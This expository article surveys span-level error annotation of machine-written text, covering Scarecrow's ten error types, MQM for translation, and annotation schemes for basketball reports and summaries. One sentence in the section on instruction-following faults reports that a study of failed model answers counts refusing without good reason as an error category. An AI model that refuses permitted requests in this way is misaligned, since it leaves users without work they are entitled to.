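# Span-level error annotation of model-written text: error types, severity scales and how they are applied

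## What it means to mark errors in spans of text

In span-level error annotation, a reader, called the annotator, evaluates a text by marking each faulty stretch and recording what is wrong with it, rather than giving the whole text one grade, as is more usual. Companies first used the method to check their translators' work, and researchers then used it to compare machine translation systems. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied it to other machine-written text, such as basketball reports, weather forecasts and news paragraphs.

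In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) mark up a paragraph written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They gave the model one sentence to continue: "The long-rumored Apple car might finally become a reality." The continuation starts plausibly, citing the Financial Times on Apple's talks with contract manufacturers about an electric vehicle. It then drifts to CarPlay, Apple's software for using an iPhone through a car's dashboard, and lists what Apple supposedly did to launch it. It ends with a stray mention of WWDC 2015, an Apple developer conference, and a joke about Mondays. The paragraph mostly seems fine at normal reading speed, but Dou and colleagues made seven marks when they went through it slowly.

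| Words at issue | Error type | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| "loose ends" | Grammar and Usage | Neither the car rumour nor the CarPlay launch makes sense as "loose ends" |
| the turn to CarPlay | Off-Prompt | CarPlay has to do with cars but not with an Apple car |
| hiring 1,200 engineers | Commonsense | An odd thing to do in the middle of a product launch |
| the CarPlay testing track | Commonsense | A track is most likely a place to drive, which CarPlay has no use for |
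| developing a Lincoln Navigator | Commonsense | Apple would develop its own car, and the Navigator already exists |
| poaching Burberry's head of product design | Commonsense | A fashion designer would lack the technical expertise for the job |
| the closing lines | Off-Prompt | The subject changes and the story does not follow |

Each mark has several parts. The span is the continuous stretch of text being marked, anything from one character or word to several sentences. The error type is the label for what is wrong with the span. In this scheme, named Scarecrow, annotators choose it from a fixed list of ten. The explanation is a sentence or so in the annotator's own words. Without it, a reader who saw only the label "Commonsense" would have to guess what is wrong with a testing track.

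The remaining part is severity, the level an annotator gives an error for how much it harms the text. Scarecrow has three levels, from a small problem to an error that almost ruins the passage. One of the training examples contains the phrase "the positive emoticons in cats", the kind of slip GPT-3 makes. Dou and colleagues put it at the middle level because the word is definitely wrong, but a reader can guess that the writer meant "emotions".

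Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, formalize the same idea. They treat a text as a numbered sequence and write each annotation as a tuple ⟨s, e, c, r⟩, where s and e are the span's start and end positions, c is the category, and r is an optional reason. The tuple has no separate element for severity, but in their translation task the only two categories are "major" and "minor", so the category records severity instead of error type. Schemes differ considerably in which parts they require, and Scarecrow requires all of them.

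A token, roughly a word or a punctuation mark, is the unit in which researchers measure the length of text. Programs split text into tokens differently. Many language models use fragments of words, whereas Dou and colleagues count tokens with Stanza, a language-processing toolkit, which puts their passages at 80 to 145 tokens. Researchers count tokens as well as marks because a single mark may cover one word or three sentences. A segment is the unit that receives one score. In the annotator guidelines in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study of translation quality by Freitag and colleagues (2021), a segment may contain one or more sentences. In Scarecrow, the whole paragraph serves as the segment.

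### Marks, ratings and preferences

The usual alternative is an overall score, which gives a whole text one rating or preference without marking its errors. Suppose several readers rated the Apple paragraph for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3. A researcher could compare that average with another model's with little effort, even over thousands of paragraphs, but couldn't tell from it whether the problem was the Lincoln Navigator or the joke about Mondays. Two readers who both answered 3 may have objected to different things.

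A rating can also depend on which other translations the judge sees. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, Koehn and Monz (2006) had volunteers judge translations for adequacy (how much of the original's meaning survives) and fluency (how good the resulting language is). Both scales ran from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "All Meaning" for adequacy and, for translations into English, "Flawless English" for fluency. The judges saw five systems' versions of a sentence side by side, and Koehn and Monz noticed that they tended to use the numbers to rank the versions. If one version was perfect and two had flaws, a judge was inclined to answer 5, 4, 3. If all three were muddled, the judge might answer 4, 3, 2, giving a 4 to a far worse translation than the one that received a 4 in the first case.

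Koehn and Monz adjusted the scores to allow for strict and lenient judges. They added to each raw judgement the difference between 3 and that judge's average, so that every judge averaged 3. They also centred each judge's scores on zero for each sentence. These adjustments make the comparison between systems fairer, but a 4 no longer has the meaning the scale originally gave it.

In pairwise preference, or A/B testing, a reader sees two texts and picks the better one. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether a new model improves on the old one, and readers don't have to decide what a score of 3 means on an absolute scale. But as Dou and colleagues point out, the result is only relative. A model can win every comparison and still write nonsense if the other model's text is worse.

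Automatic scores have the same problem. Dušek (2026), in *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, uses a one-sentence weather forecast as an example: "Skies will be mostly clear, but winds will remain strong." The forecast scores 0.184 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference, and 0.916 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. A language model asked to rate its factual accuracy gives it 3 out of 10. None of these scores would help anyone repair the sentence. Kasner and colleagues use the same forecast with two annotations that would help. One marks the clear skies as contradicting the data, which have rain on Monday and Wednesday. The other marks the winds as impossible to check, because the data contain no wind speeds.

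So marks are better for diagnosis, but they take more work and can miss some problems. Dušek calls span annotation harder and more subjective than scoring. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, make the same distinction between "analytic" methods, in which annotators look for specific errors, and "holistic" ones, in which they answer questions about the text as a whole. They recommend holistic methods for quickly checking whether a translation meets its specifications. They also observe that an error is always a departure from some specification. If the client for a service manual does not care about style, clumsy style is not an error, and an annotator following the specification will not mark it.

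Merit is hard to capture with error marks. Two paragraphs with no marks can differ greatly in how interesting they are, and a reader would report that difference if asked which one they preferred. Omissions are also hard to mark, because a missing sentence leaves no words to highlight. And a researcher who wants to rank systems from marks must first decide how many small errors equal one large one, which a reader does implicitly when giving an overall score.

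### The readers who could not tell

Few people would have taken on the extra work of marking spans in open-ended text if overall judgements had kept working well. Dou and colleagues open their paper with evidence that one popular kind of overall judgement had stopped working. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read five passages of a little over a hundred words, all from one genre (stories, local news or recipes). People had written some of the passages, and either GPT-3 or its smaller predecessor GPT-2 had written the rest. The readers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and then gave a reason or suggested a change.

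Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Readers who judged text from GPT-2 were correct 57.9% of the time, a small but statistically clear advantage over chance. Readers who judged text from GPT-3 were correct 49.9% of the time. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers' confidence was about the same in both groups, with about half of the answers "definitely" one thing or the other.

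Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations that readers in the GPT-3 group gave for judging a passage to be human or machine-written. They found nearly twice as many comments on form (47% of their labels) as on content (25%). Readers most often mentioned spelling, grammar and punctuation, all of which GPT-3 handled well. They also contradicted each other, with some citing a passage's formality or grammar mistakes as proof of a human author and others citing the same features as proof of a machine. One reader was sure that no machine would understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that passage.

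Clark and colleagues then trained 1,170 new readers. Some got written advice on what to look for, some did three practice rounds with the answers explained, and some compared human and machine passages side by side. The practice rounds worked best and brought accuracy to 55%, though the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. They also shifted readers' attention towards content, doubling the share of comments about it to 50%.

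The experiment asked readers who wrote each passage, not what was wrong with it. A reader could notice that Apple would hardly develop a Lincoln Navigator and still guess "human", since people write silly things too, so a wrong guess doesn't show that the reader missed the error. The passages were also short, and the job paid $1.25 for five of them, or up to $2.25 with training, which did not encourage slow reading. The experiment does undermine the practice of measuring a text's quality by having whoever takes the job guess quickly at who wrote it.

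The finding also does not hold for every reader. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that people who often write with language models almost always recognise the output of much newer models, while other people perform near chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, similarly concludes that this ability appears to depend on the reader.

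Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers should move towards asking whether a text is useful to somebody. Dou and colleagues instead kept the crowd workers but changed their task. They thought that ordinary people, with an hour or two of training and a list of things to look for, could find faults in fluent text that they would miss when giving only a general impression.

### From adequacy ratings to error spans

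Most of the methods for marking errors in spans of text already existed in translation, where overall ratings came first. The American ALPAC report of 1966 defined an evaluation of machine translation based on "intelligibility" and "fidelity". Two similar measures, fluency and adequacy, were the official human measures in 2006 at the first shared task of WMT, a yearly workshop where research groups submit translation systems for comparison. WMT switched to ranking systems against each other in 2008, and in 2017 to Direct Assessment, in which a judge rates each translation on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. Developers could not use any of these methods to see which part of a translation was wrong.

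From the late 1990s, as Lommel and colleagues recount, many translation companies used standard lists of error types, such as the LISA QA Model, with twenty-five types, and SAE J2450, with seven. An engineering body drew up SAE J2450 for car service manuals. A reviewer marked errors, ranked them by severity (a misspelt "receive" counts for less than a "not" missing from a critical instruction) and converted the count into a percentage. But companies kept adapting the lists to their own needs, so the same translation might score 99% under one version and 93% under another. To address this, Lommel and colleagues published Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in 2014, a shared set of error types from which each user selects.

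In 2021 Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to research systems, having professional translators mark errors in the output of leading entries to WMT 2020. They justified the expense by arguing that any score or ranking already depends on identifying errors and other imperfections, even if the judge never writes them down. Writing them down produces what they call a "platinum standard", from which researchers can derive different scores by weighting the kinds of error differently. They credit the idea to MQM.

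There are reasons to doubt that readers judge text against a mental list of faults. The judges in Koehn and Monz's evaluation seem to have been comparing versions rather than listing faults. If Clark and colleagues' readers did have such lists, one reader took the same item as a sign of a human author and another took it as a sign of a machine. The premise may describe a careful professional better than a hurried volunteer.

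Dou and colleagues released Scarecrow later in 2021 and published it in May 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It extended error marking from translation to open-ended writing, where annotators have no source text to compare against and must rely on the prompt and their own knowledge. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler procedure for translation, called ESA. Annotators mark error spans and their severity but not their types, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

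ESA also makes Freitag and colleagues' premise easier to test because the same person marks the errors and gives the overall score for each segment. A researcher can compute a second score from the marks alone and see how much the two scores differ. Later evidence from ESA and other schemes provides this kind of test.

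## The ten error types of the Scarecrow scheme

*SCARECROW* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the Scarecrow paper, reports that the ten types are based on linguistic analysis, on errors the researchers saw in generated text, and on what briefly trained crowd workers can manage. The researchers drafted the types from the first two, then revised them over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. In the main data set, an annotation is one worker's complete pass over a paragraph. If the word means the same in the pilot, twelve or thirteen workers annotated each paragraph.

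The pilots were "ontology-free", meaning that workers had no list to choose from and marked whatever seemed wrong. In their 2022 abstract, Dou and colleagues attribute the ten types to these rounds alone, but in their longer account the analysis comes first. The list is therefore only partly a record of what bothers readers, since the researchers had a draft before the crowd helped revise it. They consulted the crowd because generated text is meant for laypeople, and they thought the errors most worth fixing were those that people with no expertise in language processing can recognise.

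Each text consists of a prompt and a continuation. The prompt is the first sentence of a real English-language news article, and the continuation is one paragraph, either written by a model or taken from the same article. Annotators mark only the continuation. They know that a person wrote the prompt, but not who or what wrote the continuation.

### The list

Dou and colleagues sort the ten types into three groups. Language errors concern which ideas the text expresses and whether it expresses them coherently and consistently. Factual errors are statements the reader knows to be wrong. Reader issues are places where a reader would need outside help to understand a word or check a claim. The examples below are theirs, some shortened.

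| Group | Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar and Usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | "An easy fix for foggy car windows is run the heater" |
| Language | Off-Prompt | Text unrelated to the prompt, or contradicting it | A remark about visiting the dentist, after the prompt "Dogs are the new kids" |
| Language | Redundant | Repeated words or ideas, or too much of one topic | "poor service or service that is bad" |
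| Language | Self-Contradiction | Text that contradicts an earlier part of itself | Amtrak will lay off many employees but has no plans to cut employee hours |
| Language | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits none of the four types above | Frightened cats "breaking apart different parts of the brain" |
| Factual | Bad Math | Faulty arithmetic or conversions | Half of 500,000 followers comes to "some 4,000" |
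| Factual | Encyclopedic | Facts that the annotator knows are wrong | "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" |
| Factual | Commonsense | Violations of a basic understanding of the world | A spa that stitches custom-made dresses |
| Reader | Needs Google | Specific claims that the reader would have to look up | "Jose Celana, an artist based in Pensacola, FL" |
| Reader | Technical Jargon | Words that take expertise to understand | "photovoltaic" |

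Each span has exactly one error type. If the same words contain two errors, the annotator marks them twice, with spans that overlap partly or completely. Technical Jargon spans tend to be single words and Commonsense spans tend to be phrases, while Off-Prompt spans are longer and may include whole sentences.

Some types are broader than their names suggest. Grammar and Usage covers badly chosen words, such as "loose ends" in the Apple paragraph, as well as broken syntax. Redundant covers a text that keeps returning to one topic, even if it never says the same thing twice. The project's website, *Scarecrow* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), has a good example for visitors to practise on, with a prompt about a search for someone called Luke. In the continuation, the police suspend the search at 9 p.m. on Thursday, resume it at 7 a.m. on Friday, suspend it again at 9 p.m., and carry on like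 this until Sunday. Most of the sentences are technically new information because the day keeps changing, but almost any reader would find the passage repetitive.

Bad Math covers only mistakes in calculations on quantities in the text, mistakes in conversions between fixed units, and wildly implausible currency conversions. Dou and colleagues teach the boundary between Bad Math and Commonsense by varying the price of a phone. A phone priced at £1,000 ($18,868) is Bad Math because the conversion is absurd. At £10,000 ($18,868), the exchange rate is believable but the price is not, so the error is Commonsense. A phone at £1,000 ($1,868) gets no mark. A claim that nearly 100,000 astronauts live above the South Pole is also Commonsense, because the number is ridiculous but doesn't come from a calculation.

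Dou and colleagues concede that common sense is hard to define precisely, and their working definition is non-encyclopedic knowledge plus basic reasoning. To separate Commonsense errors from Encyclopedic ones, an annotator can imagine looking up the correct fact. An encyclopedia would list Japan's prime ministers, but it would be odd to find an entry stating that a toaster is smaller than a person, so a mistake about the toaster's size is a Commonsense error.

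### Contradictions, repetitions and antecedents

Scarecrow labels a continuation that contradicts the prompt as Off-Prompt and one that contradicts itself as Self-Contradiction. In one Off-Prompt example, the prompt states that China has set a new record for economic growth, and the continuation says that the Chinese economy fell 10% this month. The error would be Self-Contradiction if the continuation itself had first reported the growth record and then the fall.

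This is because Dou and colleagues use the prompt to judge both whether a model stays on the subject and whether it keeps to the facts it was given. Off-Prompt therefore covers two faults with little in common: changing the subject, as in the dentist example, and contradicting the prompt, as in the example about China's economy. A researcher who wanted to count every contradiction in a set of texts would have to read the explanations as well as the labels.

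For Redundant and Self-Contradiction errors, the annotator also marks a second span, the antecedent, which is the earlier passage that the error repeats or contradicts. In one example, McDonald's is considering a design to replace its "cardboard packaging", and a spokesman then says that the new design will minimise the "plastic bag". The annotator marks "plastic bag" as the error and "cardboard packaging" as the antecedent. By convention, the later passage is the error, though a reader often cannot tell which of the two statements is false.

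An antecedent makes a mark easier to check because readers can compare the two passages. For Redundant, the comparison is usually enough, and workers tend to write explanations like "This was already stated." Self-Contradiction takes more explaining, and one worker argues the point by asking how anyone could end up with a title after losing in the finale.

Such arguments can be wrong. In another of Dou and colleagues' examples, the Mall of America plans to lay off and furlough hundreds of employees and has no plans to restrict the hours that workers can work. They call this a Self-Contradiction because furloughed workers are restricted from working. But the statement about hours could easily refer to the staff who remain, since a company can cut jobs without changing anyone else's hours. The antecedent at least lets a second reader see what the first one had in mind and disagree with it.

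*SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) presents a scheme for marking errors in machine-written summaries of books and films. Its annotators also select the earlier passage whenever they mark a repetition or an inconsistency.

### Why reader issues are not errors

One of the example sentences is about an 800-megawatt photovoltaic plant in Chile, built for a record low cost of $129 per megawatt-hour. Dou and colleagues mark at least three things in it. "Photovoltaic" is Technical Jargon for a reader who does not know the word. The plant's size and its cost are each labeled Needs Google, because an ordinary reader cannot tell whether the figures are reasonable. The sentence may still be perfectly accurate.

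Dou and colleagues forbid annotators to look anything up, because they want them to classify what they read rather than check facts. A Needs Google mark therefore means that somebody would have to verify the statement, and Dou and colleagues hope that every such span in reputable journalism would turn out to be true. Technical Jargon is also only a potential problem, since what counts as jargon depends on the reader's expertise. Articles written by people drew more reader issues (marks of these two types) than any model's text did. If these marks counted as errors, a reporter who gave names, dates and figures would score worse than one who stayed vague, so Dou and colleagues leave them out when they compare total error rates.

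If a model invents an artist in Pensacola and a newspaper names a real one, an annotator who has heard of neither will mark both as Needs Google, and neither mark will count towards a text's error total. The total therefore includes only falsehoods that the annotators recognised, and they are likely to miss obscure fabrications.

Schemes whose annotators have more data or expertise can draw this line differently. Kasner and colleagues use the data to decide that the winds in their weather forecast are impossible to check, so the mark holds for every annotator. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with degrees in seven fields, from physics to law, to mark answers to questions from Reddit. One answer describes uranium as a fairly rare element, which the expert marked as false, citing the World Nuclear Association.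 Most Scarecrow annotators would probably have chosen Needs Google or missed the error.

### Three hard sentences

Some of the examples Dou and colleagues use to illustrate the definitions could fit more than one error type.

One example sentence describes a gas containing "phyto-romatic acid, a common chemical element in the periodic table". Dou and colleagues label it Encyclopedic because acids aren't elements, and they also use it to show that the choice of label depends on what the reader knows. A reader who only suspects a mistake should choose Needs Google, and one who finds the acid's name baffling could mark those words as Technical Jargon. All three labels would be correct under the definitions, but only Encyclopedic would add an error to the total. There is even a case for Commonsense. The acid is apparently made up, so nobody can know any facts about it, and a reader who rejects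 the sentence is reasoning from what acids and elements are.

The second hard case is a passage about wildfires that begins "Now in 2021" and goes on to say that this year's record heat has had global repercussions in 2017. Dou and colleagues choose Commonsense, because events in 2021 cannot affect 2017. But the conflicting dates are both in the text, so an annotator could just as well mark "2017" as a Self-Contradiction with "2021" as its antecedent. The reader has to know that causes come before their effects, which could be a reason to choose Commonsense. However, the Mall of America example counts as a Self-Contradiction even though the reader has to know what a furlough is.

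The third concerns Melody Mitsugi, 28, who had never given her children cheese toast before her husband "drew a map of it on her toast". The official type is Incoherent, but the explanation, that one can't exactly draw a map of cheese toast and probably wouldn't draw it on toast, sounds like an appeal to common sense. The definition is not much help, because it reserves Incoherent for text that is confusing although it is grammatical, not redundant, on prompt and not contradictory. That rules out the other four language errors but does not rule out the factual ones.

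One possible rule is to mark an error Commonsense if the reader can tell what the sentence claims, and Incoherent if not. Someone ordering a dress at a spa is easy to picture but wrong, so the error is Commonsense. A cat that breaks apart its own brain to keep the other parts from escaping is much harder to picture, so the error is Incoherent. These labels match those of Dou and colleagues. The toast example falls somewhere between the two, because a man drawing on toast is clear but a map of toast is not. An annotator could mark the words once for each type, but one mistake would then count as two.

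### Blurred types and coarser groups

Dou and colleagues consider Off-Prompt the error type most in need of refinement. In one example, the prompt asks whether the reader would rather be outdoors in the fresh air than stuck inside with ringing phones. GPT-3 continued with more questions, such as whether the reader can leave work at work or is flexible enough to cover holidays. They acknowledge that this is not literally off the prompt, but it looks out of place beside continuations that proceed with the article. They also found that workers marked Off-Prompt more often than any other error in human-written articles, and they suspect a high rate of false alarms. News stories move away from their first sentence, and a reader who sees only one paragraph may not be able to tell a new angle from a digression.

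Incoherent has a different weakness because it is the fallback type. It saves annotators from itemising every error in a hopeless passage, which Dou and colleagues imagine would otherwise be "splatter-painted" with other types. But an annotator who has marked three sentences as Incoherent may not go on to look for a contradiction inside them. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model in the study, had surprisingly few Self-Contradiction marks. Dou and colleagues think its text was so incoherent and so far off the prompt that it rarely made a clear point to contradict. It's also possible that annotators left some contradictions unmarked, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

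As a remedy, Dou and colleagues propose to "back off", which means merging the detailed labels into coarser ones after annotation. A researcher could replace the ten types with the three groups, or record only whether a word has any mark at all. They could also widen spans from a few words to the whole phrase or sentence. Annotations can't be made finer afterwards, which is why Dou and colleagues ask workers for the smallest span that contains the problem. They list backing off as future work and did not test it.

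The hard cases suggest how far it would help.

| Example | Competing types | Would the three groups settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The £10,000 phone | Bad Math, Commonsense | Yes, both are factual errors |
| The shrinking Chinese economy | Off-Prompt, Self-Contradiction | Yes, both are language errors |
| Phyto-romatic acid | Encyclopedic, Needs Google, Technical Jargon | No, factual error or reader issue |
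| The 2021 heat felt in 2017 | Commonsense, Self-Contradiction | No, factual or language error |
| The map on the toast | Incoherent, Commonsense | No, language or factual error |

The three groups resolve the confusions that the definitions already handle fairly well, but the difficult sentences involve types from different groups. For the heat and toast examples, a researcher could record only that something is wrong, and would lose the diagnosis that made span marking worthwhile. Even that would not settle the acid example, because someone must still decide whether a reader issue counts as an error.

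Error types with different boundaries might work better. Goyal and colleagues have a single type for ungrammatical or nonsensical text, and their instructions to workers include obvious commonsense errors in it, so a worker would not have to choose between types for the map on the toast. But the map would then get the same label as a missing verb. This was acceptable in their study because it was not about grammar. They added their language types mainly so that workers would have somewhere to put other kinds of "badness" and would keep the rest of the list for narrative problems.

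### Faults that one paragraph of news cannot show

Each continuation in Scarecrow ends at the first sentence boundary after 80 tokens. Dou and colleagues chose paragraph-length text because it is long enough to show a model's abilities, while several paragraphs would be hard for crowd workers to annotate and would introduce larger narrative errors. They left longer texts to later work.

Goyal and colleagues studied summaries of about 35 or 40 sentences. Besides inconsistency, they define three coherence errors that have no Scarecrow type: a character who appears without introduction, a mention of an event or object as though the reader already knew about it, and an abrupt change of scene. A machine-written summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* contains two of these within a few lines. Mr. Lorry explains where Miss Manette's father is before the reader has learned who Mr. Lorry is, and then the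 story moves abruptly to a courtroom, where a Mr. Darnay is accused of treason.

Goyal and colleagues argue that schemes like Scarecrow are not useful for summaries, because stories GPT-3 wrote from an opening line or two hardly ever had these faults and mostly suffered from repetition. They print only three such stories. A Scarecrow annotator could mark the jump to the courtroom as Incoherent, but the label would not show that the problem was a missing transition, which a developer would need to know to fix the summaries.

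Some faults only show in longer texts. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and sorted the inconsistencies into 19 subtypes. A few could occur within a single paragraph. In one example, a lady in nineteenth-century London takes out her iPhone, which a Scarecrow annotator could mark as Commonsense. Others, such as abandoned plot elements, forgotten abilities and shifts of style, emerge only over the whole story. Annotators cannot mark an abandoned plot element in a Scarecrow continuation, because the text breaks off by design and open threads are expected.

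A character whose name changes after 6,000 words would still meet the definition of Self-Contradiction, but the annotator would have to remember the original name. Li and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to extract passages that seem prone to contradiction, compare them in pairs and quote both sides of each contradiction. Their list is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong in a long story than of what human readers could reliably mark.

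A Scarecrow prompt is only an opening sentence, so the continuation has no instructions to disobey. Text written in response to instructions can have other faults. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model diagnose about 7,000 failed answers by 83 models on 35 test sets and group the errors into 17 categories. Some overlap with Scarecrow's types, such as computation errors, factual errors and irrelevant content. But the second most common category is omitting something the task required, and others cover misreading the task, breaking the required format and refusing without good reason. An unjustified refusal may be grammatical, coherent, true and entirely about the request, in which case a Scarecrow annotator would have nothing to mark. The comparison with Scarecrow is loose, since many of the tasks involved code or calculation and the diagnosing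 model named only the first major error in each answer, without marking a span.

Sachdeva and colleagues did mark spans, and three of their five error types have no counterpart in Scarecrow. The first covers false assumptions in the question. For example, someone asked how prisoners get so muscular on terrible nutrition, and the expert objected that not every prison serves terrible food. Scarecrow cannot record this because its annotators never mark the prompt. The second type covers unhelpful examples, analogies and links. The third covers incomplete answers. Because missing words cannot be highlighted, the experts mark the part of the answer that falls short, such as an account of copyright that leaves out creative works beyond music and lyrics, and explain what it lacks. For tasks like translation, Dou and colleagues suggest instead marking the part of the source text that the output leaves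 out.

They also suggest a type called Generic, perhaps for dialogue, to cover text that is coherent and correct but offers nothing new. Complaints of this kind have since become common. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes text read like low-quality machine output. Their answers included low information density, formulaic structure, wordiness and an unsuitable tone. A Scarecrow annotator could mark wordiness as Redundant where the text repeats itself, but a bland paragraph without repetition would probably get no marks.

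## How error lists are built for translation, factual reporting and style

An annotator needs something to compare a text with. Annotators check a translation mainly against the source text, a game report against the record of the game, and a summary against the article. For an essay or a short story, they may have only a reader's idea of good writing. Error lists for these tasks contain very different types, partly because annotators can check different things and partly because researchers looked for faults in different places.

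### Translation

In 2018 the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group at W3C, the web standards body, published a draft of the full MQM list, with over 100 error types. Its editors derived the types from existing quality assessment systems and arranged them in a tree, with specific types under general ones. Users can choose their level of detail, from marking only Accuracy and Fluency to using every type, though the editors recommend checking as few types as the user's requirements allow.

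Freitag and colleagues used a much shorter list to study news translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They adapted it from a core version of MQM with the help of expert translators who had used MQM before.

| Group | Types | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, Omission, Mistranslation, Untranslated text | Differences in content between source and translation |
| Fluency | Punctuation, Spelling, Grammar, Register, Inconsistency, Character encoding | Faults in the language of the translation |
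| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, Inconsistent use | Non-standard or shifting technical terms |
| Style | Awkward | Clumsy but correct wording |
| Locale convention | Formats for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers and times | Formats that are wrong for the readers' country |
| Non-translation | None | A segment too garbled for the annotator to separate its errors |

The list also has Other, for anything else, and Source error, for mistakes that were already in the original.

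Omission and Addition can be defined for translation because a translator is supposed to carry over everything in the source text and add nothing. An annotator can compare the two texts clause by clause, marking content found only in the source as an Omission and content found only in the translation as an Addition. Freitag and colleagues let annotators highlight the omitted words in the source. Scarecrow's annotators could not identify Omissions and Additions this way, because nearly everything in a continuation is an addition to the prompt, and nobody has specified what else it should contain.

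The W3C draft separates Accuracy from Fluency in the same way. An annotator must compare a translation with its source to judge Accuracy, but can judge Fluency in any text. One of the draft's examples is "I cannot recommend this too highly", which could be strong praise or a polite refusal to give any. If the source was clear, the error is Ambiguous translation, under Accuracy. An annotator who has only the English sentence would have to choose Ambiguity, under Fluency.

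The draft has a separate branch, called Verity, for translations that match their source but don't suit their readers. In one example, a character in a novel sees people dressed in black and thinks of a funeral, but in the readers' country people traditionally wear black to weddings. Freitag and colleagues left Verity out of their list, so an annotator who noticed such a problem would have had to use Other or leave it unmarked.

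They added Non-translation after a pilot because picking out individual errors in a badly garbled segment would have been meaningless. The annotator marks the whole segment once and can't mark anything else in it. After the same pilot, they added several Locale types to make that group consistent, but remarked in a footnote that merging all the Locale types into one might have been better.

The order of the list also affects the error counts. If one stretch of text has several errors, Freitag and colleagues ask annotators to mark only the most severe. If the errors are equally severe, annotators choose whichever type comes first in the list, and Accuracy comes before Fluency. A phrase with a mistranslation and an equally severe grammatical error would therefore add only to the Accuracy count, whereas a Scarecrow annotator would mark the words twice. This rule raises the Accuracy count at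 the expense of the Fluency count, which affects comparisons between them.

Translation specialists are still revising MQM. In a later version of the top-level list, W3C moved "Improper exact TM match" out of Accuracy. This type covered wrong translations taken from a translation memory, a store of earlier translations, so it described how an error arose rather than what was wrong with the text. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024) presents the version that the volunteer MQM Council now maintains and credits it with a clearer structure for planning improvements. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) adapted an MQM list to Asian languages because they thought that lists designed around European languages led to less accurate annotations.

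### Game reports

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had annotators check 21 basketball reports that neural systems had written from game statistics. Their list has only six types:

- Incorrect number covers figures and spelled-out numbers.
- Incorrect named entity covers people, places, organisations and days of the week.
- Incorrect word covers any other wrong word.
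- Context error covers a phrase that misleads because of what surrounds it.
- Not checkable covers statements that are impossible to check or would take too long.
- Other is a last resort.

Thomson and Reiter developed these types through pilot annotations and aimed mainly to keep them simple. They tried more linguistic types, such as Incorrect referring expression, but some annotators struggled to understand them. They also considered a Nonsense type for sentences in which annotators had trouble marking specific errors. In one such sentence, the Suns had "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a 118-0 record in a playoff series, although the game was not a playoff game. Thomson and Reiter left this type out because it was hard to define and they wanted a short list.

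Freitag and colleagues faced much the same problem and made the opposite choice, perhaps because the two groups needed different things from the annotations. Freitag and colleagues needed a score for every segment, and a very bad segment can get the worst score. Thomson and Reiter asked for a correction with each error, which is impossible when a sentence describes a game that never took place.

Thomson and Reiter also had to decide what counts as true, and they chose to have annotators compare reports with what actually happened rather than with the system's data. If a system has no information about the Suns' next game but correctly writes that they will play away against the Boston Celtics, the annotators don't mark an error. They would have to mark one if they were checking against the system's data. Thomson and Reiter think their approach is closer to what users want. It is also easier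 for annotators who follow basketball, since they can rely on what they know and on the websites they normally use.

The drawback is that invented statements go unrecorded when they happen to be true. A developer would want to know that a system invents fixtures, even if some of them turn out to be real. Thomson and Reiter acknowledge that other researchers may prefer the stricter approach.

Some of the labels depend on how the annotator would correct the sentence. In another of Thomson and Reiter's examples, Lou Williams scored 14 points and had 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill scored 30 and had 6. The system wrote that Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds. An annotator could mark two incorrect numbers or one incorrect name. Thomson and Reiter ask for the version with the fewest errors, so the annotator marks one incorrect name, but following this rule doesn't establish whether the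 system confused the players or the figures.

A single error type can also cover errors with different causes. *Generation Challenges* (2021), a report on a competition to find accuracy errors in similar texts, counts 474 number errors and 317 name errors in 60 basketball reports. Some number errors were figures miscopied from the data, and others were failed calculations, such as a half-time score that the system had to add up from two quarter scores. Both have the same label, although a developer would probably fix them in different ways.

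### Summaries

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, took their error types from linguistic theory. They began with frame semantics, which describes a statement as a relation (such as approving), its main participants (who approved what) and its circumstances (when and where), any of which can be wrong. They then added errors in the links between statements and errors that make a statement impossible to verify.

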